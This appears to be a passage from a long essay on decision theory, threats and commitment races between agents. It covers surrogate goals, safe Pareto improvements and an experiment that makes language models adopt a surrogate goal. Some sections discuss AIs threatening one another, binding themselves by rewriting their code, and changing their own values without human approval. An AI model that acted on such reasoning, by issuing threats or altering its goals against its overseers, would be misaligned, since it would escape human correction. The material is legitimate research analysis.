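The rule deters an aggressor only if she takes the target's policy into account before she throws away the wheel. If she can't tell drivers apart, her decision depends on whom she expects to meet. Suppose every other driver either follows Samin's rule or always swerves for a committed opponent, and both kinds would agree to a coin toss. By our calculation, she gains by committing if more than one driver in 21 always swerves. If 1% of the other drivers have also thrown away their wheels, she gains only if more than about 35% always swerve. If two drivers each expect to gain by committing,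 both will commit and they will crash.

### The blackmailer can be stubborn too

A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk made the more basic objection to Samin's post that a threatener and a target face the same choice. Each can adapt to what the other will do or commit to a course regardless. Proponents of LDT tell the target to commit to refusing, so that a threatener who adapts will leave him alone. But the threatener can also commit to carrying out her threat, and then a target who adapts will give in.

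Mechanical Blackmail hides this problem because Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the blackmailer adapts. She sends her letter only if she foresees payment. If we let her choose her policy as well, the story looks like this:

| | Blackmailer sends the letter only if she foresees payment | Blackmailer sends the letter whatever she foresees |
|---|---|---|
| Victim always refuses | No letter, nobody loses anything | Each loses $1,000,000 |
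| Victim pays only a blackmailer who would have sent the letter anyway | No letter, nobody loses anything | Victim pays $1,000 |

As in Chicken, two outcomes are stable. Either the victim is stubborn and the blackmailer adapts, or the blackmailer is stubborn and the victim adapts. LDT's supporters expect the first, but the payoffs alone don't rule out the second. Being stubborn helps the victim only if it changes the blackmailer's policy, whereas the blackmailer gains $1,000 from every victim who adapts to hers.

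Derek Parfit, who devised the hitchhiker story, described a contest of this kind in 1984. Two people share a desert island. One makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, then enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by visibly becoming someone who ignores all threats. Parfit remarks that the master foolishly failed to threaten that he would disregard any such change. That threat would have made it riskier for the slave to free himself.

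At the end of Parfit's story, the master forgets that his former slave has changed and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and they both die. Parfit thought it had been rational to become a person who ignores threats, but irrational to refuse the coconut. Schwarz later said much the same about blackmail.

### Why agents might commit too early

If being stubborn helps only when the other side adapts, each side wants to become stubborn first. Kokotajlo (2019) called this a commitment race in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, since each party gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to.

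Kokotajlo describes agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to any credible threat unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Among such agents, the one who commits first can largely control those who commit later.

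Which agent commits first depends on what each knew about the other's commitment when it made its own, not on the clock. Suppose AI A commits on Monday and AI B on Friday. If A had predicted on Sunday what B would do, and B knew nothing about A, then B effectively moved first, because A had to adapt to a commitment that B hadn't made yet.

Thinking can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage. If it works out what the others will demand, it has a reason to give in, and they may foresee this. So each agent has an incentive to commit while it still knows very little, although all of them would do better if they learned more first. Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so an agent has the same incentive to become updateless early.

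*The Commitment Races problem* illustrates the danger with two AIs that each decide to punish bullies severely but define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Many years later they meet and are locked into all-out war.

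These two standards can lead to very different divisions. Suppose the AIs have twelve planets to share, and the second has no use for more than six. The Nash solution gives them six each, because that maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI eight planets and the second four, so that each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If the first AI insists on eight and the second on six, they claim fourteen planets in total. Under the rule from the Ultimatum game, a deal would fail between a quarter and a third of the time, depending on which AI made the demand. Kokotajlo's AIs do much worse because they have committed to punishing each other as well as refusing.

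Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo doesn't find this very reassuring. People do make brutal threats where nobody keeps order. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she couldn't bind herself to do it. An AI might be able to bind itself by altering its own code. It might also be able to prove this more easily than a person could, and its victims might find it harder to retaliate. Still, Kokotajlo says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

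One commenter objected that a commitment has no effect unless the other side sees it. A driver who wears a blindfold can defeat an opponent who throws away her steering wheel, and if both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw away the wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is rather like making a commitment. This seems right, because the driver has decided to act on his present beliefs about his opponent and let her adapt to him. If both drivers do this, they can still crash.

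### Being updateless is not enough

A natural reply is that an updateless agent has no need to hurry, because whenever it learns of a threat, it can do what it would have been best to commit to beforehand. Samin makes this reply, arguing that it shouldn't matter if the other player commits first, since an agent can decide when to use a piece of information and when to disregard it.

Anthony DiGiovanni accepts part of this in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. Suppose one of Kokotajlo's AIs committed to the Nash solution only because it had never heard of the alternative. An updateless agent can correct such a mistake by asking what a wiser version of itself would have committed to. But it still has a reason not to let its demand depend on the other side's, because the other side could exploit that dependence. If both agents reason like this, they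 are back in a game of Chicken in which neither can see what the other is doing. Each goes straight if it thinks the other is likely enough to swerve, and they may not start from the same beliefs.

For the payoffs in Samin's table, "likely enough" means more than about 95.2%, if we leave out the coin toss. Two agents that each start out 96% sure the other will swerve will therefore both go straight, even though neither has been careless given its own beliefs.

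In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) argues that there is a basic trade-off between learning and holding firm. Soto starts with a puzzle called Counterfactual Mugging, in which someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. If it lands tails, he pays you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. Once you have seen heads, paying just costs you $100, but an updateless agent pays anyway.

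Now suppose the outcome depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd, instead of on a coin. You could work out the digit, and knowing it might be useful for other purposes. But if you would act on what you learned, you lose the chance of the $450, so you have a reason not to find out.

In Chicken, information about the other driver has the same drawback. If you look before you decide, and swerve whenever she goes straight, you will never crash. But if she knows that you do this, she will always go straight. If you refuse to look, she can't take advantage of you this way, but you may crash. Even thinking about what she is likely to do counts as looking. Abram Demski, who defended FDT against MacAskill, has described two updateless agents in this position as in "a race to make the most uninformed decision."

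Soto argues that Samin's suggestion of learning everything and then choosing what to use doesn't remove the trade-off. If the choice depends on what you have learned, the other driver can influence it, and if it doesn't, you might as well not have learned it. The argument is convincing for agents that can predict each other in detail. Human drivers are less exposed to this influence, because an opponent usually can't tell which of several considerations will decide what they do.

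Soto doesn't conclude that disaster is likely. An agent may notice that most facts are safe to learn and avoid only the few that aren't. Agents that stake everything on their early beliefs may also die out, much as gamblers go broke if they bet all their money whenever the odds look good. But if an agent always adapts, bullies may take most of what it has. Soto thinks there is a less than 50% chance that superintelligences will be able to avoid commitment races easily and coordinate from the start.

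### Yudkowsky's reply

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky said that commitment races happen only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent who seems committed. Under his rule, someone who demands $6 from him in the Ultimatum game gains no more than she would by asking for $5, no matter how early she committed.

Kokotajlo mostly agreed. An agent who responds like this isn't the kind he had in mind, because it cares how the demand came about. But he wasn't confident that people would build AIs that reason this way. Experts asked today for a theory of rationality will probably name CDT, EDT or standard game theory, all of which recommend giving in once the other side has committed.

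Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without making much progress. He didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory, and thought the solution might simply be for everyone to race as cleverly as they could. Yudkowsky acknowledged a basic structural problem that he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution would need.

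DiGiovanni argues that a policy of insisting on fairness solves the problem only if almost everyone powerful enough to matter adopts the same policy, or if the other side adapts to yours. He doubts the first because agents that share a decision theory may still model a situation differently or have experience of different opponents. The second is hard to count on because the other side may refuse to adapt to you for the same reason you refuse to adapt to them.

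The other side can even try to punish the policy itself. Suppose you consider $5 fair and she wants $7. She could look at how you define fairness and punish you more severely the further your definition is from hers. If you adapted to her, you would adopt her definition. Soto raised this possibility, and Yudkowsky answered that sensible agents won't play a game that the more sophisticated player wins. He said that if an opponent insisted on playing it, he would refuse her unfair offers however sophisticated she became, and it "sucks to be them!" Soto replied that the person who refused would also lose out on money he could have had.

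As this exchange shows, Yudkowsky's rule ensures that nobody gains by making an unfair demand of someone who follows it. But the rule can't prevent every such demand, because some opponents won't have taken it into account or will have bet that the target doesn't follow it.

DiGiovanni finds a similar gap in Yudkowsky's 2013 compromise, in which two bargainers who disagree about fairness can settle on a deal that gives each side less than it thinks fair. In DiGiovanni's example, a friendly AI faces Clippy, an AI that cares only about paperclips. Clippy is confident that the friendly AI will back down if serious conflict is a danger. Agreeing to the compromise procedure would remove that danger, and the friendly AI might then demand more, so Clippy declines. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would find it hard to verify what the friendly AI would have demanded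 if Clippy had declined.

### What might favour the target

A threatener and a target who face the same kind of choice may still face different risks. In Mechanical Blackmail, a stubborn blackmailer has to be more than 99.9% sure that her victim will adapt, though she wouldn't need to be so sure if punishing the victim would do her little harm. She can also avoid all risk by staying silent, an option the victim doesn't have.

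Fair demands are also easier to reconcile, since two agents can both get half but can't both get 90%. DiGiovanni therefore expects extreme demands to be unusual. But he doesn't think we can be sure of this for AIs with very different values, especially an AI that has little to lose from a fight.

Targets may also be able to help one another. Kokotajlo notes that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is uncommon in most countries because governments suppress it. He also thinks that real agents rarely start out as pure bullies and cowards. People inherit or learn habits, such as anger at unfair treatment, that make them hard to exploit, and AIs may acquire similar habits. A bully who meets many such agents will get into a lot of fights, and they may join forces against him. Overall, he expects advanced AIs to handle these conflicts better than people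 do, though he still considers the risk too high.

Wei Dai was less hopeful. People give in even to empty threats, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. An AI that learned from people might be no better at refusing. It could also suffer more from giving in. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content if they want them to work, but a superintelligent exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI to replace them.

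The commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk saw considerations on both sides and was not convinced that those favouring the target were strong enough. That seems fair, because most of them depend on the losses from punishment and on who else is around, neither of which follows from a decision theory.

### Giving the steering wheel time to come back

If the danger comes from hasty commitments, one remedy is to make every commitment wait before it takes effect. A protocol proposed for this purpose uses a shared system that records when each party commits, such as the Ethereum network or an international body. It has three basic rules:

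- Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, and its maker can still withdraw it.
- Before the period ends, each party secretly registers whether it will withdraw. It reveals this decision afterwards, and the system checks that it hasn't changed.
- Only the party that committed later may make its decision depend on what the earlier one decides.

Suppose Alice throws out her steering wheel one second into the game, and Bob throws out his a second later without seeing her do it. Normally they would be certain to crash. Under the protocol, both wheels come back after a minute. Bob committed second, so he can register the decision "I withdraw if Alice doesn't." Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob swerves.

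In this version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 10, and the one who swerves hits a hedge and loses 20. Both can do better under a further rule that lets Alice make her decision depend on a later commitment by Bob. He offers that, if she withdraws, he will stop, declare her the braver driver and pay her 1. She then gets 11 instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20.

The protocol makes a tie much less dangerous, but agents would still race because committing first is still an advantage. Even with the protocol, Bob could go straight anyway and hope that Alice loses her nerve. The protocol also works only if people use it. An agent that would gain from a ruthless commitment has good reason to make it outside the protocol, so the other participants would have to agree to punish anyone who did. They could agree on this more easily before they knew who would benefit from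 ruthlessness.

### Could a superintelligence solve the problem?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that there is no real hurry to commit. An agent has to commit before it looks at what others have committed to, but it can think for as long as it likes before looking. Superintelligences in distant parts of the universe, which can influence each other only by simulation, could therefore take their time choosing sensible demands.

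They might still claim slightly too much between them, so the post describes a way to keep the damage small. In its example, two agents dividing a pie each commit in advance to taking 51%. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. When they meet, each punishes the other for the overlap and then for the punishment. They end up with 47% each, and 6% of the pie is lost.

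The second penalty is meant to discourage gambling. Without it, an agent could claim 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asked for only 30%, and would be no worse off if the gamble failed. But the penalty also leaves both agents with much less when their disagreement is larger. By our calculation, each would get only 20% if both claimed 60%, and nothing if both claimed two thirds. The method therefore works only if the two agents already have similar ideas about what is fair.

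Within days, the author had lost much of the confidence expressed in the title. In a note of 13 April, the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it. In a note of 16 April, the author described a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose you add an exception to your commitment and give in to anyone who turned into a rock without knowing about the exception. The exception seems harmless to you, because it can't have encouraged those rocks. But if everyone adds it, an agent does best by turning into a rock as early and as ignorantly as possible, and the race to commit first begins again.

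A commenter on the post thought that refusing could still work, because it punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. If many agents hid their unfair demands behind rocks, other players would come to suspect and refuse every rock. The author conceded that this might be the better argument, but pointed out that it works only if the agent who became a rock foresaw the refusal, at least roughly. A simple agent can't simulate a much more complex one, but it might still guess the complex agent's decision correctly if that decision rests on simple reasoning that both can follow.

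*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan 2025) presents part of a project at MATS, a research training programme, on how well language models predict each other when they can't communicate and their interests partly conflict. In a comment on related work, Chan says that some recent models consider acausal decision theories when they play such games, and that this seems to help them avoid betraying exact copies of themselves. Cooperating with a different model is harder because it requires an accurate idea of how that model reasons. A model that merely assumes others reason as it does may cooperate and be exploited, and Chan cites some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5 was vulnerable to this.

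## Drawing threats towards a substitute goal

Two parties who commit before seeing each other's commitments can end up in a fight that neither wanted, even if both follow a sensible decision theory. Some researchers therefore try to make the fight less harmful instead of relying on refusal to prevent it. Their main proposal is that an agent adopt a surrogate goal, which is an extra goal that doesn't really matter. The agent responds to threats against this goal exactly as it would to threats against what it cares about, in the hope that threateners will target the surrogate goal instead.

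In unpublished work in 2016, Caspar Oesterheld proposed drawing threats towards a substitute goal, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named the idea "surrogate goals" in a blog post the next year. Yudkowsky independently thought of a similar idea but argued that it would fail.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a woman who fears death threats and makes herself care intensely that nobody ever creates a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A blackmailer can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere, and she may well pay, because the idea horrifies her. But if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she is still alive. Few people could change their goals like this, so Baumann has AI systems in mind.

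### Burning money instead of buying advertisements

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Bob has an AI agent that makes decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob has told his agent to mind Alice burning $100 of her own money as much as it minds the advertisements, she can threaten to burn the money instead.

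Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $400 and earn Alice $400, that the advertisements would cost him $2,000, and that his agent gives in to such threats 80% of the time.

| | Alice threatens to advertise | Alice threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (80%) | Bob loses $400, Alice gains $400 | Bob loses $400, Alice gains $400 |
| Agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat (20%) | Bob loses $2,000, Alice loses $100 | Bob loses nothing, Alice loses $100 |
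| Average | Bob loses $720, Alice gains $300 | Bob loses $320, Alice gains $300 |

Alice can still extort money from Bob with the surrogate goal in place, and he still loses $320 on average. The goal saves him only the damage from threats she carries out. If his agent gives in with probability *p* and the threatened damage is *D*, he saves (1 − *p*)*D*, and Alice loses nothing by switching to threats against the surrogate goal. This is true for any *p*, so Bob doesn't need to know how his agent bargains or should bargain.

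### Improving a bargain without predicting it

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. To tell whether a deal is one, people usually have to agree on what would happen without it. In Chicken, for example, a driver who is sure that the other will swerve turns down a coin toss to decide who swerves, because she expects to do better without it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that if both drivers are this confident, no agreement will look good to both.

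A safe Pareto improvement avoids this difficulty. It is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, define it for players who let representatives play a game Γ for them. If Π(Γ) is the outcome the representatives reach and **u** lists what each player gets from it, a new game Γ<sup>s</sup> is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ when

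$$\mathbf{u}(\Pi(\Gamma^{s}))\;\ge\;\mathbf{u}(\Pi(\Gamma))\quad\text{with certainty.}$$

In one example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each country's parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or yield it, with or without raising an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both commissions always raise armies, and if both also demand the desert, there is a war. The parliaments can do better by telling their commissions not to raise armies and to treat conflicting unarmed demands as if they were as bad as war.

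| What the commissions choose | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies, as the commissions count them | Payoffs without armies, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3 each | −3 each | 1 each |
| One demands, the other yields | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both yield | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The second and third columns are identical, so the commissions face the same choice as before and should make it the same way. The countries do at least as well without armies as with them, whatever the commissions would have chosen. Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because a country that disarmed alone would lose 5.

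Oesterheld and Conitzer need two assumptions for this. The first is that representatives never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. This second assumption is easy to accept if each parliament pays its commission according to the third column, but harder if the commissioners care about their country and know that a clash is now harmless.

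Bob's surrogate goal works similarly, except that only Bob, the target, changes his goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts it as an approximate safe Pareto improvement if Alice chooses to burn money whenever this would cost her slightly less than carrying out the original threat. Any threats she carries out then do less harm, and neither side has a reason to change how much it demands.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the idea to Chicken itself. In their version, a crash gives each driver −9, and any other outcome gives the two of them 6 in total. Each driver first writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. They promise to act on what they wrote, unless both wrote "dare", in which case they avoid the crash and together pay an outsider 24. Each still ends up with −9, so neither has a reason to choose differently than in the original game. They sell the right to this payment beforehand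 and share the proceeds. An outsider who thinks that each will write "dare" one time in six expects to be paid one time in 36, so she will pay up to 2/3 for it. This works only if the drivers keep costly promises to her and she has no influence over what they write.

### Would the threatener switch?

In the business example, Alice makes $300 either way, so a small difference could lead her to stick with the original threat. *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, also by Baumann, points out that she may know things about her costs that Bob doesn't. Suppose a friend sells her the advertisements for $80. She then averages $304 by threatening to advertise and $300 by threatening to burn $100, so she ignores the surrogate goal.

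Bob could tell his agent to take the burning of $80 as seriously as $100 of advertising. But this makes threats cheaper for everyone else. If the agent still gives in 80% of the time, a threatener who pays full price for advertisements needs to gain only $20 from Bob's departure to make a threat worthwhile, down from $25. A more generous rate draws threats away from Bob's business more reliably, but it also attracts more of them. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models the same problem when only the threatener knows how much each kind of threat would damage her reputation.

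Making threats less attractive is risky too. Baumann warns that threateners might punish people for adopting surrogate goals that make extortion harder, by targeting what those people originally cared about. He therefore wants a surrogate goal to leave the agent neither easier nor harder to threaten than before. This balance is difficult to maintain as circumstances change. For example, better mining could make platinum spheres cheap. The law also forbids death threats but not threats to make spheres.

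A threatener may also try to threaten both goals at once. If the woman's surrogate goal were to prevent murders, a single death threat would target both that goal and her survival. Baumann suggests caring more about larger spheres, so that someone who wants to make a bigger threat threatens to make a bigger sphere. Shared goals are also a problem, because if a woman's relatives want her to live but each have a different surrogate goal, a blackmailer can pressure the whole family only by threatening her life.

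### Would the threatener believe it?

Once Alice has switched, Bob would like his agent to refuse every time, because a refusal no longer harms him. Alice can work this out, so she will go back to threatening advertisements unless she can check that the agent really minds burned money.

People usually judge what others care about by watching what they do. But an agent with a good surrogate goal does nothing about it in ordinary life, because that would waste effort, so an observer sees no sign that it cares. Baumann thinks an agent might have to put resources into the goal to be believed, or designers might build AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect. Announcing the goal before adopting it also helps, because an agent that already has the goal would rather keep it secret. If nobody believes the agent, threateners go on threatening its original goal, and it responds as it did before.

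Yudkowsky objected that the new goal wouldn't last. An agent that truly hates platinum spheres would want to protect itself from threats to make them, so it might adopt another surrogate goal or remove the first. Baumann replies that it could commit itself not to change its goals again, though he isn't sure how it should do this. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals. If acting as though it hated the spheres is the best policy, it acts that way, as a follower of FDT pays the driver after reaching the city. The theories that recommend refusing threats therefore also make surrogate goals easier to maintain.

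### Surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026 Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money as they respond to ordinary threats. They compared four methods:

- Prompting: the model reads an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning: further training teaches the model to give the same answers to both kinds of threat.
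- Three steps: the model first decides whether someone is threatening to burn money. If so, it rewrites the text as an ordinary threat, then answers the rewritten text in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals.
- Three steps with a trained translator: the same, but with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The conversation is fresh because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less willing to give in. This deals with Bob's temptation by keeping the agent from knowing that the threat is harmless.

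The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the substitute version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money, and in a third version it makes a pointless threat. The researchers sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario. They measured the squared difference between how often the model gave in to the substitute threat and how often it originally gave in to the ordinary one. An average of 0.001 would mean a difference of about three percentage points.

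They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but no one makes a threat, to check that the models didn't start protecting banknotes in general.

| Method | Match between responses to substitute and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Much worse than the others | A bit over 5 percentage points if the model reasoned in writing first, over 10 if it didn't |
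| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Training the translator made little difference to this ranking. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in tests of general ability. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus score much worse, mostly because it refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method because it has the fewest side effects.

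The results have limits. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, and all three models are now old. The agents could only give in or refuse. A real business could also answer hostile advertisements with its own, but it isn't obvious what the matching response to burned money would be.

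In early tests, some models never gave in to any threat. A model that always refuses already treats both kinds of threat alike, which would have made the task trivial, so the researchers told these models to give in to very damaging threats. The experiment shows that a model can behave as though it had a surrogate goal. Because nobody played the threatener, it doesn't show that anyone would choose to threaten that goal.

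### Demanding more because conflict is cheap

Making conflict less harmful may encourage people to take more risks, as insurance can. If Bob knows that a failed negotiation will only burn Alice's money, he may build a more stubborn agent. Alice can foresee this, so she has less reason to accept the substitute.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda of April 2026 treats this as a central open question. An agent could promise to demand the same share whether or not the other side joins the scheme, but that may not be enough. In the agenda's example, the agent demands 60% of a pie in either case, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't join. The agent keeps its promise, but still demands more because of the scheme. The agenda leaves open whether the other side should insist on a stricter standard that would hold the agent to 50%.

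The parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to use, which creates a new bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes. They found that letting players pay each other made safe improvements much more common, but also tended to make it harder to agree on one.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies another kind of improvement, called renegotiation. Both sides keep their original demands but agree on a less destructive response if these clash. The agenda gives the example of two agents negotiating over the values of a future superintelligence. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. If both have accepted renegotiation, they still make these demands, but each then tries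 to seize power without the device. They could also simulate a war and accept the result, much as armies have sometimes let two champions fight for them.

DiGiovanni and his co-authors show that, under certain assumptions, each agent will choose to renegotiate, and none will end up worse off than if it had given the others everything they demanded. Each agent must be able to verify how the others would have behaved in different circumstances, and must expect that an agent that rejects renegotiation won't bargain harder against those that accept it. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out how much the result depends on these assumptions.

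The main concern in the agenda is that people or early AI systems will rule out such schemes by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve the change, and the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe improvements, to write advice for AI companies, and to prepare to hand some of the research to AI assistants. It expects advanced AIs to use safe improvements without its help, but isn't confident enough to rely on this. It has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

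### Substitutes and refusal

A surrogate goal is useful only if people make some threats and carry them out. If refusal always worked, Bob would do better to refuse, since he would lose nothing instead of $320. Oesterheld himself has pointed out that a strategy can improve on what agents would otherwise have done without being the best one available to them.

In the business example, if Bob always refuses and has no surrogate goal, he loses $2,000*q* on average, where *q* is the probability that Alice threatens him anyway. Refusing is better than the surrogate goal when *q* is below 16%. But Bob may have no idea what *q* is, and he doesn't need to know it to adopt a surrogate goal. A surrogate goal also takes nothing away from Alice, unlike a commitment to refuse, so she has less reason to resist it.

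An agent can also combine a surrogate goal with a commitment to refuse threats. If the mechanical blackmailer had built a machine to burn her own money instead of publishing her information, the few refusers she threatened by mistake would have lost nothing. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first and committing to refuse afterwards, so that anyone who punishes the refusal targets the surrogate goal. But a threatener who expects the commitment has good reason to object before the agent adopts the surrogate goal, while she can still threaten something that matters.

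## The emperor's bear: people who apply the rule to their own lives

People can't change their own code to adopt a surrogate goal, as an AI system might, but some have tried to make a policy of refusing threats part of their character. The blogger known as Ziz wrote *Narrative Breadcrumbs vs Grizzly Bear* for readers who wanted to act on decision theory even when their lives were at stake, and ended the post with a test.

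An emperor has captured you and taken you to a forest, where he likes to watch his pet bear chase and kill people. You can't outrun the bear, but you have a 25% chance of tiring it out by dodging around trees. The emperor would rather not set the bear on people who won't put up a good chase, because they spoil its training. So you shout that if he releases it, you will stand still and bare your throat. He can read faces with 99% accuracy. He studies yours through a spyglass, says you won't do it, adds that he would have let you go if it had been true, and opens the cage.

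A follower of CDT runs, because a 25% chance of escape is better than none, but a follower of FDT stands still, for the same reason she would refuse to pay a blackmailer whose letter had already arrived. If standing still means certain death, and the emperor reads both kinds of captive equally well, the two policies compare as follows.

| What the captive would do | Emperor reads her correctly (99%) | Emperor misreads her (1%) | Chance of death |
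|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | Goes free | Bear kills her | 1% |
| Run | Faces the bear, dies three times in four | Goes free | 74% |

If his accuracy is *a*, standing still is the better policy when

$$1-a<0.75a,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad a>\frac{4}{7}\approx 57\%.$$

This is far below the 99.9% that a victim of Mechanical Blackmail needs, because running is so dangerous that the captive gives up little by standing still. If she could escape nine times in ten, the emperor would have to be right roughly 91% of the time.

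The captive also differs from a blackmail victim in that she is the one making a threat. She says she will spoil the emperor's sport, even though she would lose her own chance to escape. Once the cage opens, her threat has failed, and she must decide whether to carry it out anyway. Gauthier thought it rational to keep a promise even when doing so leaves you worse off, but he eventually decided it was not rational to carry out a failed threat.

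### What the emperor has to be accurate about

When *Less Wrong* readers later discussed the dilemma, one remarked that it would be strange to know how accurate the emperor is about people who feel as committed as you do, which is the accuracy the argument needs. The emperor might be right about captives in general and still be poor at judging the few who sincerely mean to stand still.

Suppose that 99 in 100 captives would run. An emperor who released the bear on everybody, without looking at anyone's face, would be right 99% of the time. But his decision wouldn't depend on what you would do, so standing still would give up your 25% chance for nothing. However accurate he is overall, standing still is the better policy only if he is less than three quarters as likely to release the bear on someone who would stand still as on someone who would run.

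The same reader thought that if the emperor is that good at judging people like you, you shouldn't run, because running amounts to choosing to have the bear released. FDT recommends the same. A real captive, though, would see only an open cage and a bear, and couldn't tell from them how the emperor had made his decision.

### Learning to believe in the theory

Ziz assumes that standing still is right and asks how a person could become able to do it. She thinks people often follow a principle because it makes them feel virtuous. She calls such feelings "narrative breadcrumbs" and thinks people ignore them once a bear is charging. They would fire a gun at the bear without such encouragement, because they believe guns work.

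She hopes people can trust abstract reasoning in the same way. Imagine sitting in a car with no doors or roof as the bear approaches. There are a hundred numbered boxes on the floor, and a note says the key is in the box whose number is 13 times 5. You would open box 65 without any struggle of will.

But people trust guns and arithmetic because they have seen them work. Ziz acknowledges that some principles can't be vividly demonstrated, or can't be until it is too late. Refusing threats is one such principle, because a person who refuses them can't see which threats her policy prevented. Such a person can therefore become completely convinced that refusal protects her without learning whether her opponents take it into account.

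In the post's other example, you have the deciding vote in an election. The better candidate knows you would never vote for a certain riskier candidate, so she helps him win the other party's primary to secure your vote. The chance of nuclear war is 10% if he wins the election and 1% if anyone else does. He is certain to win if you vote for him and still has a 25% chance if you don't. Ziz would vote for him, because she regards the better candidate's scheme as "game-theoretic blackmail".

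The post gives the risk of war as 2.5% if you vote for the better candidate, but that leaves out the smaller risk if she wins, so the figure should be 3.25%. If she would certainly use the scheme on a voter who gives in, voting for the riskier candidate is the better policy only if she would use it on fewer than a quarter of the voters who refuse. In a real election, candidates don't plan their campaigns around one voter's character, so refusing would just raise the risk from 3.25% to 10%, and everyone else would bear that risk too.

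A later comment under the post, written in the post author's voice, says the bear was a poor example because standing still looks submissive. The commenter sees vengeance as the natural model for timeless decision theory and speaks of "collapsing timelines". This means acting in a way that should have prevented your situation from arising, even when all your evidence indicates that it has. The comment also alleges, without evidence, that the institute behind the theory once paid a blackmailer who kept escalating his harassment until its staff believed he could not be reasoned with.

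Vengeance goes well beyond refusal, because an avenger goes out of his way to hurt someone rather than just withholding what the threatener wants. Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers excludes retaliation. FDT also doesn't require anyone to ignore signs that refusal isn't working. If you have refused several times and the threats keep coming, your opponents probably can't predict you, because opponents who foresaw your refusals would rarely make so many threats. A policy of refusing at first and giving in after that would lose very little protection against opponents who predict accurately.

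### Claims that the theory has harmed people

The discussion of the bear took place under a *Less Wrong* post that made a much more serious charge, that a flaw in FDT had led several highly intelligent people to their deaths. The post argues this with a lethal version of Mechanical Blackmail, in which a curse will kill both parties unless the victim pays $1,000. The objection is the same as Schwarz's, except that the victim faces death instead of ruin.

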